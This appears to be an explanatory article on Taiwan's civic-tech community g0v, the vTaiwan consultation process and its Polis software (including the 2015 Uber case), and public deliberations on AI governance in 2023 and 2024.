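# g0v, vTaiwan and Taiwan's public deliberation on AI

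## How g0v and vTaiwan began, and who runs them

g0v (pronounced "gov zero") is a Taiwanese community of volunteer programmers, designers, journalists and activists who build software for public use and press the government to open up its data. It dates from late 2012. In 2014 and 2015 some of its members built vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on digital laws, after a government minister asked them to. In 2023 and 2024 vTaiwan's volunteers and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda for short) both asked people what rules they wanted for AI, though they worked separately and with different partners.

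Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and the economist Glen Weyl have pointed to Taiwan as a place where technology strengthens democracy. Whether they are right depends partly on who did what. Taiwan's efforts have involved volunteers, cabinet ministers and a government-run petition site. One programmer, Audrey Tang, has worked both with the volunteers and in the cabinet.

### Two grievances in the autumn of 2012

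House prices were a contentious issue in Taiwan in 2012. President Ma Ying-jeou had campaigned for re-election on housing justice, and parliament had passed a law that put the actual price of every property sale on a public register. On 16 October the Ministry of the Interior opened a website where anyone could look up those prices, but the site kept crashing for most of the month. Three days after the launch, four engineers at Google's Taiwan office put the same data on a working map, which cost them NT$500 (about 17 US dollars).

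A cabinet minister who had once worked at Google invited the four to talks, and for a while cooperation looked likely. Then the press compared the NT$500 map with the expensive official site, and the ministry blamed the engineers' automated copying for some of its downtime. On 14 November the ministry replaced the street addresses on its site with images of the text, which a program cannot easily read. The map closed soon afterwards. According to a case study from the European Democracy Hub, people online were angry that officials could not present the data properly themselves yet obstructed those who could.

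Over the same weeks, the government was running a 40-second television advertisement for its "Economy Power-Up Plan". Instead of describing the plan, the advertisement told viewers that it was too complicated to explain and that people should get on with it. So many YouTube viewers reported the clip as abuse that the site's automatic filter classified it as spam and blocked the government's account for two days. Four programmers had entered a 24-hour contest run by Yahoo with an idea for online window-shopping. The advertisement annoyed them so much that they dropped the idea and built a picture of the national budget instead. It showed each agency's spending to scale, and visitors could rate an item as useful or strike it out. The project won NT$50,000. One of the four, Chia-liang Kao, registered a web domain with a zero in place of the o in "gov", and the team spent the prize on a hackathon,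 a day of collective programming open to anyone. On 1 December 2012, the hackathon filled an 80-seat auditorium at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy.

g0v also uses the zero in its web addresses. Taiwanese government sites have "gov" in their addresses, and for many agencies, changing the o to a 0 opens the volunteers' version of the same site. Programmers call this "forking", which means copying a project whose code is open and developing the copy in their own direction. They may later offer the changes back to the original, which they call merging. g0v contributors release their work as free software, so an agency that prefers the volunteers' version can adopt it. The European Democracy Hub points out that g0v's Chinese name can also suggest a "provisional government", as if the real one had lost its right to rule.

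### How a leaderless community gets work done

g0v has no leaders and is not a legal entity. As members told Coca, in *Meet G0v, the Open Source, Digital Community Transforming Democracy in Taiwan*, its "principle #0" is that nobody represents g0v, and they insisted that this applied to them too. Their motto runs: "Don't ask why nobody did this, admit you are the nobody first."

Most of the momentum comes from the hackathons, which take place at least every two months and drew about 120 people each in 2017. Anyone can propose a project, and people who like the idea join in. Between hackathons the work continues online, with code and notes open to all, so newcomers can see what a project needs and contribute it. Organisers rarely set goals or restrictions, according to Liu and Chiang's *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (2024), a study that Wikimedia Taiwan carried out for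 moda. Most participants work unpaid, although foundations or the government support a few projects. Liu and Chiang note that decisions take a long time, projects lose touch with one another, and there may be nobody to replace an experienced contributor who leaves. Agencies also have no main contact to sign a contract with, so Liu and Chiang advise officials to pick individual projects and work closely with those.

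The free digital dictionary Moedict came out of this way of working. The Ministry of Education's official Mandarin dictionary was out of date and had drawn complaints for years. In 2013 g0v contributors called for volunteers to go through it. More than 500 people joined online and found problems in more than 4,000 entries. The campaign grew into Moedict, which Tang helped to develop. The ministry gave its authorisation, and the volunteers put Moedict under an open licence. Over the years they added Taiwanese Hokkien, Hakka, and translations into English, German and French.

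Records of political donations were harder to obtain because the state refused to help. A 2004 law required candidates to disclose their donors, but the Control Yuan, the branch of government that audits officials, kept the records on paper. Citizens had to visit during office hours, and they could print pages but not photograph them. In 2014 volunteers set out to copy everything, and people online typed in roughly 300,000 records from the copies. In 2017 Mirror Media, a media company, ran a second round with g0v, and journalists used the results to trace corporate money in policymaking. A 2018 change in the law gave citizens digital access to the records. Liu and Chiang credit the g0v project with that change, which is plausible, though the journalists had also added pressure by then.

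With both the dictionary and the donations, volunteers did a job that the state had neglected and used the result as their argument. Liu and Chiang call this "advocacy achieved through demonstration". It works best when the problem is data that is missing or badly presented. It also depends on who takes part, and programmers tend to be young, educated men. The 2018 g0v summit drew more than 600 people, about 60 percent of them first-time attendees, and its programme included a workshop on the rights of deaf people. That is some evidence of openness to newcomers, but the figure doesn't show how many of them came from outside the usual circles.

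### The Sunflower occupation and a minister's request

In March 2014 the Kuomintang, then the ruling party, tried to rush a trade agreement with China through the legislature. The public had learned of the deal only a few days before the signing, and critics complained that the government had negotiated it in a "black box". Students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement.

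g0v contributors set up the communications that linked the people in the building with supporters online. They also made tools for monitoring the police and for coordinating and distributing donations. Tang had a hand in livestreaming the protest, as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ambassador Audrey Tang* recounts. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), an entry in an online database of participatory methods, goes further and credits g0v with organising the movement alongside student activists. That is too much. The European Democracy Hub describes a protest that students led and for which g0v supplied the infrastructure, and a community in which nobody can speak for the rest would have had trouble organising an occupation anyway.

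The Kuomintang lost heavily in the local elections later that year. An independent candidate, Ko Wen-je, became mayor of Taipei and invited g0v participants onto a task force to make the city's budget readable, much as the programmers at the Yahoo contest had done for the national budget. The national government, which the protesters had fought in the spring, stayed in power but changed its approach. In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio (a cabinet member with no ministry of her own), came to a g0v hackathon and asked for help building "a platform for rational discussion" of policy, open to the whole nation. Participedia describes her request as one of the government's efforts to win back public trust.

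The volunteers agreed, and Tang joined the work at Tsai's invitation. They called the process vTaiwan. The v stands for "virtual", although the process combines online discussion with in-person meetings. It maps opinions online using Polis, open-source software in which people vote on one another's short statements.

g0v volunteers administer vTaiwan and lead its discussions. People from the Science and Technology Law Institute, a body affiliated with the government, help by stripping the jargon from proposals so that outsiders can follow them. Participedia reports that the government also pays for vTaiwan, without being able to give a budget. More important than the money, probably, is that a consultation goes ahead only if the relevant government body wants it. Volunteers shape what comes out of vTaiwan, then, but they have only a partial say over what goes in.

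### Audrey Tang's posts

Tang is the person foreign readers are most likely to associate with g0v and vTaiwan. A programmer and former Silicon Valley entrepreneur, Tang joined g0v shortly after Kao and the others started it. The European Democracy Hub lists Tang as a cofounder, but the Oxford institute's term, "key contributor", fits the dates better. After the occupation, Tang advised the minister in charge of digital participation as an outsider, a role DemocracyNext's *Audrey Tang* calls "reverse mentor".

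The Democratic Progressive Party came to power in 2016, and on 1 October Tang took over from Tsai as minister without portfolio. Tang's office, the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), followed g0v's working habits. In 2017 its 15 staff, all of whom had chosen to work there, planned each week together instead of taking orders. Tang also routinely published transcripts of ministerial meetings. From 2018 the government held an annual Presidential Hackathon, directed by Tang, at which agencies, charities and academics proposed uses for official data. The government promised to carry out the winning projects.

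moda opened on 27 August 2022 with Tang as its first minister. Tang left on 20 May 2024, when a new president took office, and Huang Yen-nun succeeded. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministers since 2022* (2025), Huang in turn gave way to a third minister, Lin Yi-jing, on 1 September 2025. Huang had resigned to go back to Academia Sinica, as the journalist Lai reported, and Lin moved up from deputy minister. Lin was still in the post on 23 November 2026, when 魯闍 (2026), in *林宜敬受訪奧地利《標準報》 從台灣日均抵禦280萬次網攻籲慎防「養、套、殺」*, reported on an interview that the minister had given to an Austrian newspaper. Lin's subject there was cybersecurity, including the roughly 2.8 million attacks a day that Taiwan's government networks fend off. Public participation is only one part of what moda does, and not always the most pressing.

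Since October 2024 Tang has been an ambassador-at-large, one of ten the president appointed together. *Tai Tzu-ying leads list of new ambassadors-at-large*, by Chen, Lin and Yeh, describes the positions as honorary and unpaid. The others on the list include a badminton champion and the chairman of a frozen-food company. Tang still holds the post, according to the 2026 profile *Audrey Tang* from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, which gives the title as "Current Cyber Ambassador at Large". Tang continues to represent Taiwan's digital democracy abroad but has not run the ministry since May 2024.

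### Join, the government's own platform

The government also has its own participation site, Join, which its planning body, the National Development Council, launched in 2015. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can post a proposal there, and if 5,000 people support it, the responsible agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned answer. Each ministry has participation officers, civil servants who help petitioners and steer the process.

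Sometimes the answer is a change of policy. Taiwan used to ban menstrual cups, except for certain foreign products that only physical shops could sell. A group of businesswomen started a petition on Join against the ban and collected 6,100 supporters within two weeks. The authorities approved their proposal in March 2017. *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, a comparison by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, uses the case to show Join at its best. Of the 13,853 proposals people had posted by June 2022, only 289, about 2 percent, had reached the threshold.

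The Bertelsmann Stiftung nevertheless considers 5,000 a low threshold, since Latvia's equivalent site requires 10,000 signatures and Latvia has less than a tenth of Taiwan's population. Its more serious criticism is that users can comment and make suggestions on Join, but there is little real exchange between them. A petition also shows how many people want something, but not what its opponents could accept. vTaiwan's designers wanted to find terms that both sides could accept.

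### Telling them apart

g0v, vTaiwan and moda are separate, though foreign accounts often treat them as a single Taiwanese system. vTaiwan took up its best-known case, the dispute over the ride-hailing company Uber, in August 2015, when the Kuomintang was still in government and Tang was not yet a minister. moda was created seven years later.

Join adds to the confusion because Liu and Chiang trace its basic idea to vTaiwan, and some profiles of Tang wrongly attribute Join's 5,000-signature rule to vTaiwan. Officials must respond to a Join petition that reaches 5,000 signatures, but they can decline to discuss an issue on vTaiwan.

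g0v remained independent of the state after Tang, one of its contributors, joined the cabinet. The government had promised to move polluting factories off farmland by 2016, but lobbying by the factories' owners blocked the plan. In 2020 an environmental group, Citizens of the Earth, brought the problem to a g0v hackathon. More than fifty programmers volunteered to build a website where people could report new factories without giving an exact address, because many neighbours were afraid to identify themselves. By June 2022, with Tang still a minister, the site had received more than 4,200 reports.

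## How vTaiwan and its Polis software find agreement

vTaiwan takes an issue through four stages, which its organisers call proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Polis, which vTaiwan describes as one of many tools, does its work in the second.

### Four stages, and who can stop an issue

vTaiwan holds a small hackathon every Wednesday, in person and online. Programmers, civil servants, lawyers, journalists and students attend, and any of them can propose an issue for discussion. If the responsible government body and vTaiwan's facilitators both accept it, participants research the issue and list the people it affects.

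The opinion stage lasts about a month. Organisers publish background documents with a glossary, and send those affected a questionnaire that also asks who else should receive it. On an online forum, anyone can put questions to the government and expect an answer within a week. People also vote on statements in Polis, and the organisers publish the raw results with a report on which statements most people support and which divide them. According to Participedia, two in-person meetings determine whether the issue needs another month of opinion-gathering or can move on.

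In the reflection stage, officials meet invited experts and stakeholders while the public watches a live stream and sends in questions. The facilitator and the agency meet beforehand to prepare an agenda. The facilitator leads the discussion from facts to feelings, then to interpretation, and finally to decisions.

In the legislation stage, participants and officials look for a rough consensus, which is agreement broad enough to act on without unanimity or a formal majority vote. Organisers write it up as a guideline, a policy or a bill. The government can refuse an issue at the start without giving reasons, but it must accept the final recommendation or explain why it will not. Beth Noveck, who directed New York University's Governance Lab, told Horton (2018), in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, that most such projects around the world suffer because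 they do not bind governments, but she considered Taiwan's "far more institutionalized".

### From votes to a map

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the people who built the software, explains how it works. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's. The designers left out replies because reply threads let individuals pull a conversation off topic, and vTaiwan's facilitators wanted to spend less time moderating nested arguments.

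The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, because rows made up mostly of averages would crowd the middle of the map.

With 98 statements, each person's votes amount to a position in a space of 98 dimensions. Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce this to a flat map. The first axis is the direction along which participants differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining difference. People who voted alike usually appear close together. Those who voted on only some statements would land too near the centre, so Polis multiplies their distance from it by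 the square root of C/Cp, where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 out of 100 moves twice as far out.

Polis then uses k-means clustering to look for opinion groups, which are sets of people who voted alike. The method starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To save computing time, Polis first forms 100 small clusters and then combines them into two, three, four or five larger groups. It keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups, and a new number must come out best four times in a row before the display changes. Polis always draws at least two groups, even if opinions form a smooth spectrum.

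Polis does all this without analyzing the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any adaptation, but it also cannot detect when two statements mean the same thing.

Organisers write the opening question and usually some "seed" statements, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Moderators can approve new statements before others see them, or remove them afterwards. Small and colleagues admit that this can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

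The version of Polis described in 2021 also shows statements more often if they attract agreement and few passes, help to separate people on the map, or are new. A statement without votes gets a ninefold boost, which falls to twofold after 15 votes, and Polis squares the combined result. This feature did not exist during the Uber consultation, so moderators limited the number of statements more strictly than they did later.

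### Scoring agreement across groups

A large group can outvote a small one, so Polis also offers a score that takes the groups into account. Small and colleagues call it group-aware consensus; another name is group-informed consensus. For each group, Polis calculates

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results together. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score just as disagreements do. The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted at all a value of one half, and they prevent one or two early votes from producing an extreme result.

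Take an invented conversation with a group of 80 people and a group of 20, in which everyone votes on both statements.

| | Agrees among the 80 | Agrees among the 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement two | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement one has more supporters, but statement two ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it. Ranking statements by support across groups that usually disagree is called bridging. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, relies on a related idea.

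The score protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. Suppose statement one had the same 80 supporters, but 64 were in the large group and 16 in the small one. Its score would be about 0.61, higher than statement two's. The same number of people would object, but they would be spread across both groups. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the software divides participants into groups. They also fall as the number of groups rises, because each group adds another fraction to multiply by, so it makes little sense to compare scores between conversations.

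### The Uber consultation of 2015

Uber came to Taiwan in 2013. Its UberX service let people carry passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence, which the transport ministry considered illegal. vTaiwan's earlier procedure depended on all the domestic parties joining a working group, so that nobody could later deny there was a consensus. Tang said in an undated talk that this did not work for Uber. This time, the organisers surveyed opinion before bringing the parties together.

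A copy of vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* preserves the opening question, which was whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. Participants had to begin their statements with "I feel", keep to one feeling at a time and avoid questions. A note explained that the system was meant to find different groups and their common ground, not to count heads.

Organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook, aiming for a mix of regions and of men and women. Voting ran from 15 July to 14 August 2015. *Sorting a Public?* (2023), an independent study by Moats and Tseng that used the daily voting data, counts 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Shareable, an online magazine, reports 3,000 participants, which is hard to reconcile with the data. Moderators removed half the statements because they judged them unclear,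 irrelevant or repetitive. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, Small and colleagues had 1,238 people and 98 statements left to analyse.

The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. Opponents worried about safety, unfair competition and Uber's lack of transparency. Supporters found Uber's drivers safer and more polite, and thought the service was regulated enough already. The map's main axis captured 22 percent of the variation in the votes and its second axis 6.2 percent, so more than 70 percent does not appear on the map.

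Both groups nevertheless wanted safety first, insurance for passengers, and fair rules that did not protect vested interests. They also accepted that taxi service was uneven and that Uber could create flexible jobs. One participant, Irvin Chen, wrote that the government should take the opportunity to bring taxis up to Uber's quality. His statement won 95 percent support across the groups, according to extracts from a 2016 post by Tang, collected by Nishio in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* Wording mattered a lot. Small and colleagues point out that Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxis could do better.

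On 27 August, Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had asked for vTaiwan, brought the parties together. A transcript on archive.tw (2015) records officials from three ministries, Uber's managers, the fleet operator Taiwan Taxi, academics and the chairman of Taipei's taxi association, who complained that guards had not let him drive his taxi into the government compound. Nearly 200 people followed online. (Tang later told Shareable that 1,875 had "attended", a number that must include people counted in some other way.)

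The organisers presented six recommendations that had joint support and conceded that some of them conflicted. The three main demands were official oversight, tax, and registration with insurance. The transport ministry's representative responded first and argued that Uber was running a business and not just a platform, because it set the fares, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. Uber's managers spoke next and stressed that 80 to 90 percent of participants wanted new regulations.

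Participants also learned things at the meeting that a vote on statements could not have shown them. In its slides, Uber promised NT$20 million of cover for passengers and third parties. When a participant asked which company had issued the policy, Uber's representatives could not name it, and Uber's lawyer and adviser, Shu-Yi Hsieh, offered to send the document to Tsai's office afterwards. Hsieh also agreed that professional licences and police checks for drivers were not the main obstacle. Getting commercial plates for the cars was harder, because a rental firm needed NT$5 million in capital and ten new vehicles. Nobody signed an agreement that evening, and one of the facilitators called the meeting "stage zero", with the real discussion still to come.

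### What happened to the rules

Tang said in an interview on archive.tw (2016) that by July 2016 the government had ratified several points: private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be painted yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick up passengers on the street. The new administration had also devised three ways to move UberX drivers to legal local services. Tang doubted that any of them would work alone, because Uber's app could keep running without a local company behind it. In another interview, which is undated, Tang summed up the consensus as tax, displayed registration and proof of insurance, and added that UberX "did not yet meet these promises".

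The government turned to penalties. Fortune (2016) reported that in October 2016 the cabinet agreed to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and in November transport officials said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps in Taiwan. That December, after the law had been amended, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2016) listed the ministry's demands as regulation, tax and insurance. Uber had still not met these demands, which were nearly the same as the three from the meeting sixteen months earlier.

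Uber stopped operating from February to April 2017. *Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (Ma, Hanrahan and three other researchers, 2019) describes this as a government suspension and reports fines of 10.57 million US dollars. Uber came back as a technology platform working through licensed car-rental agencies, which every driver had to join. Drivers also needed a background check, a professional licence, commercial plates, an approved vehicle and insurance that covered passengers. Most of the 19 drivers interviewed for the study saw the rules more positively than negatively, since they could now regard their work as legal. However, 13 of them had started after the suspension, and the sample did not include people who gave up because of the new costs. In a later, undated talk, Tang said that some taxi fleets had also begun taking bookings through Uber's app.

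Two years later the rental arrangement was in dispute. An amendment to Article 103-1 of the transport regulations, which the press called the "Uber clause", required rental services to charge by the hour or day. Their cars would have to return to the garage after each trip without taking a fare on the way back. About 5,000 Uber drivers demonstrated in Taipei on 21 April 2019. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) argued that the unstated aim was to push Uber out and protect the taxi fleets. If so, the government was doing what both opinion groups had asked it not to do in 2015.

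So the settlement held only in part. Licensing and passenger insurance became conditions of driving for Uber. The broader idea that private cars could operate through an app, outside the taxi trade, did not last. Rental agencies first took the place of private cars, and a later rule made renting by the trip impractical. It is also hard to know how much vTaiwan contributed to the part that lasted. Moats and Tseng accept that the consensus contributed to changes in several regulations, but a transport ministry would probably have demanded insurance and tax from Uber anyway.

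### How far the software and moderators shaped the result

The early research on the case came largely from people involved in it. *vTaiwan: An Empirical Study of Open Consultation Process in Taiwan* (Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes the four stages and the tools, with UberX as the case study. Tang was a minister by then, and Shuyang Lin had co-founded Tang's office, PDIS. The paper also lists Polis among its affiliations. The team was well placed to explain how vTaiwan was meant to work, but a single case described by its organisers is weak evidence that the process changed minds or produced better law than ordinary consultation would have.

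Moats and Tseng had no such stake. A data scientist at Polis recalculated the opinion groups for each of the 30 days, and the two researchers drew networks linking participants to the statements they had agreed with. They then read the statements in the order they were posted. There were four groups on the first day, three on the second and two by the third. Statements that simply praised Uber as better than a taxi began to appear that day, and the debate became more of a contest between supporters and opponents.

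Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two separate camps may have hardened the division, but they say they cannot prove it because the display, the moderators and the participants all influenced one another. Small and colleagues note that the best number of groups can fluctuate early in a conversation, so the drop from four groups to two may mean little. The networks also leave out disagreements, so they may make the camps look closer than they were. Even so, many people in each group agreed with statements typical of the other, and "anti-Uber" was a poor description of participants who liked the cheap fares but objected to the service's legal position.

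Their evidence on moderation is firmer. The opening question invited a yes or no, which already pointed towards two sides. A moderator entered the first ten statements on 30 June, two weeks before voting officially began, and went on deleting and rewording public contributions. The first ten included statements that Uber drivers should have insurance and that the company should pay tax where it operates. Small and colleagues present the agreement on insurance as emerging from the conversation. Participants did vote for it, but a moderator had introduced the subject.

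The same list casts doubt on Tang's account of the first two weeks. Tang says Uber's opponents began by demanding that Taipei cancel the company's registration, which 75 percent of them supported, and within a week had softened this to a call for the ministry to act against unlicensed passenger cars, as support rose to 87 percent. Tang takes this as a sign that Polis rewards people for writing statements with wider appeal. But the softer statement closely matches one of the moderator's ten from 30 June, so opponents do not seem to have written it, though they may have come to support it.

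People also answered each other despite the ban on replies. Statements came in waves, with praise for Uber's prices followed by complaints about how it calculated them. Some contributors tried to change the question, for instance by asking whether Uber was a taxi firm or a software company. Polis treats such a statement as one more item to agree or disagree with. Moats and Tseng suggest that the software should take some account of the text of statements, and perhaps look for at least three groups.

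### Who the voters were

The 1,737 participants were not chosen at random. They had responded to an invitation, an advertisement or a friend's post, and were interested enough in Uber to spend time voting. According to Participedia, vTaiwan's methods probably miss poorer and less educated people. Small and colleagues write that organisers stopped recruiting once numbers matched or exceeded those of a typical opinion poll. A survey of 1,000 people can represent a country if everyone had a known chance of being asked, but matching a poll's size does not make a group of volunteers representative. The 95 percent support for Irvin Chen's statement therefore describes only the participants who voted on it.

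This may matter less for finding a compromise than it seems. If the most committed supporters and opponents of Uber can both accept a rule, that is useful to a minister whatever the rest of the population thinks. But officials and journalists shouldn't present the result as what Taiwan wants, because the groups' sizes depend on who was recruited, and a group that stayed away doesn't affect the score.

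The votes also don't record how much people care. Someone who would lose their livelihood and someone mildly curious about ride-hailing each get one vote, and a harmless statement about safety can rank above a consequential one about licences. Statements posted early collect more votes than later ones. Because nobody measured participants' views before and after, the Uber data show which statements both camps accepted, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

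## The public deliberations on AI in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how AI should behave, and it gave ten teams $100,000 each. One grant funded Recursive Public, a project by vTaiwan's volunteers, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation based in the US and UK. moda ran a separate series of consultations as a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public participation in decisions about new technology. The AI Objectives Institute also turned data from moda's first consultation into an interactive report.

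### Recursive Public

The name Recursive Public refers to the plan to feed the results of each consultation into the next. The team recruited 528 people internationally, another 327 from a youth network at Chatham House and 212 in Taiwan, according to its own report, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023). These figures add up to 1,067, but the report puts the number who took part online at "700+", so some of those recruited may never have voted.

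The international group's members came from 52 countries, but 52 percent of them lived in the UK. About half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65 percent were men. The team had recruited them through social media, professional contacts and newsletters, and defended the imbalance by citing vTaiwan's practice of bringing together the affected parties rather than a representative sample of the population. That practice suits a dispute between taxi drivers and Uber better than it suits AI, because it is hard to say who the affected parties are for AI.

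The international group set the agenda by voting in Polis on what AI governance should deal with first. Its members voted on 389 statements, and 307 reached 70 percent agreement. Participants voted 75 to 6 in favor of laws to make the use of AI transparent. They rejected a world government or a single global agency for AI, but liked the idea of a permanent international forum.

The young people and the Taiwanese were asked a harder question: what principles should guide AI on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and should its answers change with the local culture? In the youth group, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70 percent agreement. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 did. Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree about AI in general and that the agreement may break down over specific decisions. This is plausible, because it is easy to favour transparency when no one has to give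 anything up for it. But different people answered the two questions, and participants wrote many of the statements, so the counts depend partly on what they wrote.

The "2 of 51" figure also makes the young people look more divided than they were. They voted 207 to 55 against the idea that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries, but 144 to 106 in favor of AI tools reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. Many seem to have wanted some local adaptation, as long as it didn't affect basic rights.

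In Taiwan, about 40 people went on to discuss the question in person. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they could not agree on who should. Most also thought that users should be able to switch between versions of an answer.

### Grouping ideas instead of people

The agenda-setting question was so broad that the votes did not sort people into clear opinion groups. To make sense of the hundreds of statements, the team used Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that groups ideas.

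Talk to the City analyzes the text of what people wrote, which Polis ignores. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, to extract the main arguments. The software then converts each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups arguments with similar numbers into clusters. A language model writes a label and a summary for each cluster. Someone who raises both privacy and energy use can therefore contribute to two clusters, whereas Polis would put that person in one opinion group.

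The team ran the tool on the 250 statements that had more than five votes and on which at least three-quarters of voters gave the same answer. People then rewrote its cluster labels. The tool had labelled one cluster "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and another "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". An analyst read the statements, saw that the first cluster was mostly about the energy and materials AI consumes and the second about using AI to protect nature, and renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism". Devine and colleagues concede that another analyst might have chosen differently.

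The team also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the youth consultation, and reported that the result closely matched summaries written by people. Claude sorted 54 statements into three themes, with 203 disagreements in total, but these figures cannot be right because the statement on women's rights alone had drawn 207.

### What the AI companies did with public input

OpenAI had not promised to act on the results, and Devine and colleagues note that, unlike vTaiwan's usual process, this one did not end in a decision. They suggested that the next trial should concern a single, concrete decision by a company. Peter Cui, a vTaiwan contributor, wrote in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance* that participants in Taiwan saw a rare chance to influence OpenAI but doubted that its developers would take them seriously.

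OpenAI later set up a team, Collective Alignment, to work on public input. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and revised some passages of the document. This was a new survey with its own participants, so it doesn't show that Recursive Public had any effect.

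Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic and CIP published in October 2023, went further than Recursive Public by using the public's votes to train a model. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, used Polis to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics. Researchers still had to choose and reword the statements, and the model was for research, not for Anthropic's customers.

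### moda's first workshops

Divya Siddarth, who had worked at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former Google DeepMind engineer, founded CIP in 2022. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) reported in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023) that it became a CIP partner on 25 May 2023 and joined CIP's programme of "alignment assemblies", public deliberations meant to steer how AI is built or governed.

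moda began with an online Polis consultation and two workshops, in Taipei in August 2023 and in Tainan in September. Participants asked whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves, and many wanted a mark on anything made with AI. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* is frank about the limits. Most people had volunteered after taking part in a related ideas contest, designers were heavily overrepresented, and some groups knew little about the topic they had to discuss.

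Tang nevertheless said in April 2024 that this work had "co-created" a constitution for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model built on Meta's Llama. The conclusions moda published from the workshops read more like advice to government and industry than rules for a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what from them went into the constitution.

### The deliberative poll of March 2024

For its next assembly, moda used a deliberative poll, which surveys randomly recruited people before and after they discuss an issue. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The subject was "information integrity", meaning whether people can rely on what they see online now that AI can produce convincing fakes.

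moda sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers from 111, the government's official short code, and received 1,760 valid responses. The organisers selected participants from these by age, gender and place of residence. They also recruited about 50 people from the digital industry directly. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of digital practitioners, and 436 completed both surveys.

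Participants had a briefing booklet, which experts had reviewed, and watched two short videos. They talked in groups of about ten on Stanford's platform, where software instead of a human moderator managed speaking time and encouraged quiet people to join in. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts. As Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* sets out, there were four topics:

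1. Is it better to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision?
2. How should large platforms use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity?
3. How should they use AI to help users maintain it?
4. How should they use AI to raise its standards?

This was a much better sample than the volunteers of 2023, but fewer than one in a hundred of those who got the text message replied. Around 88 percent of participants had been to college or university, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 percent of Taiwan's workforce. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which doesn't correct for either difference.

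### How far discussion changed people's views

In the headline results, about 85 percent wanted platforms to regulate themselves more strongly and 89 percent wanted them to detect AI-made content. Liu (2024) repeats both figures in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The fuller results in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* are less clear-cut.

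| Proposal | Agreed after discussion | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Platforms that harm it by misusing AI should pay large fines | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| AI systems that break the standards should be suspended until corrected | 83.5% | −6.9 |
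| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-made content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-made content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The first topic contrasted self-regulation with government supervision, but participants rated each proposal separately, and large majorities gave primary responsibility to both industry and government. The 85 percent figure therefore does not mean that people preferred self-regulation. They wanted somebody to act and supported nearly every proposal.

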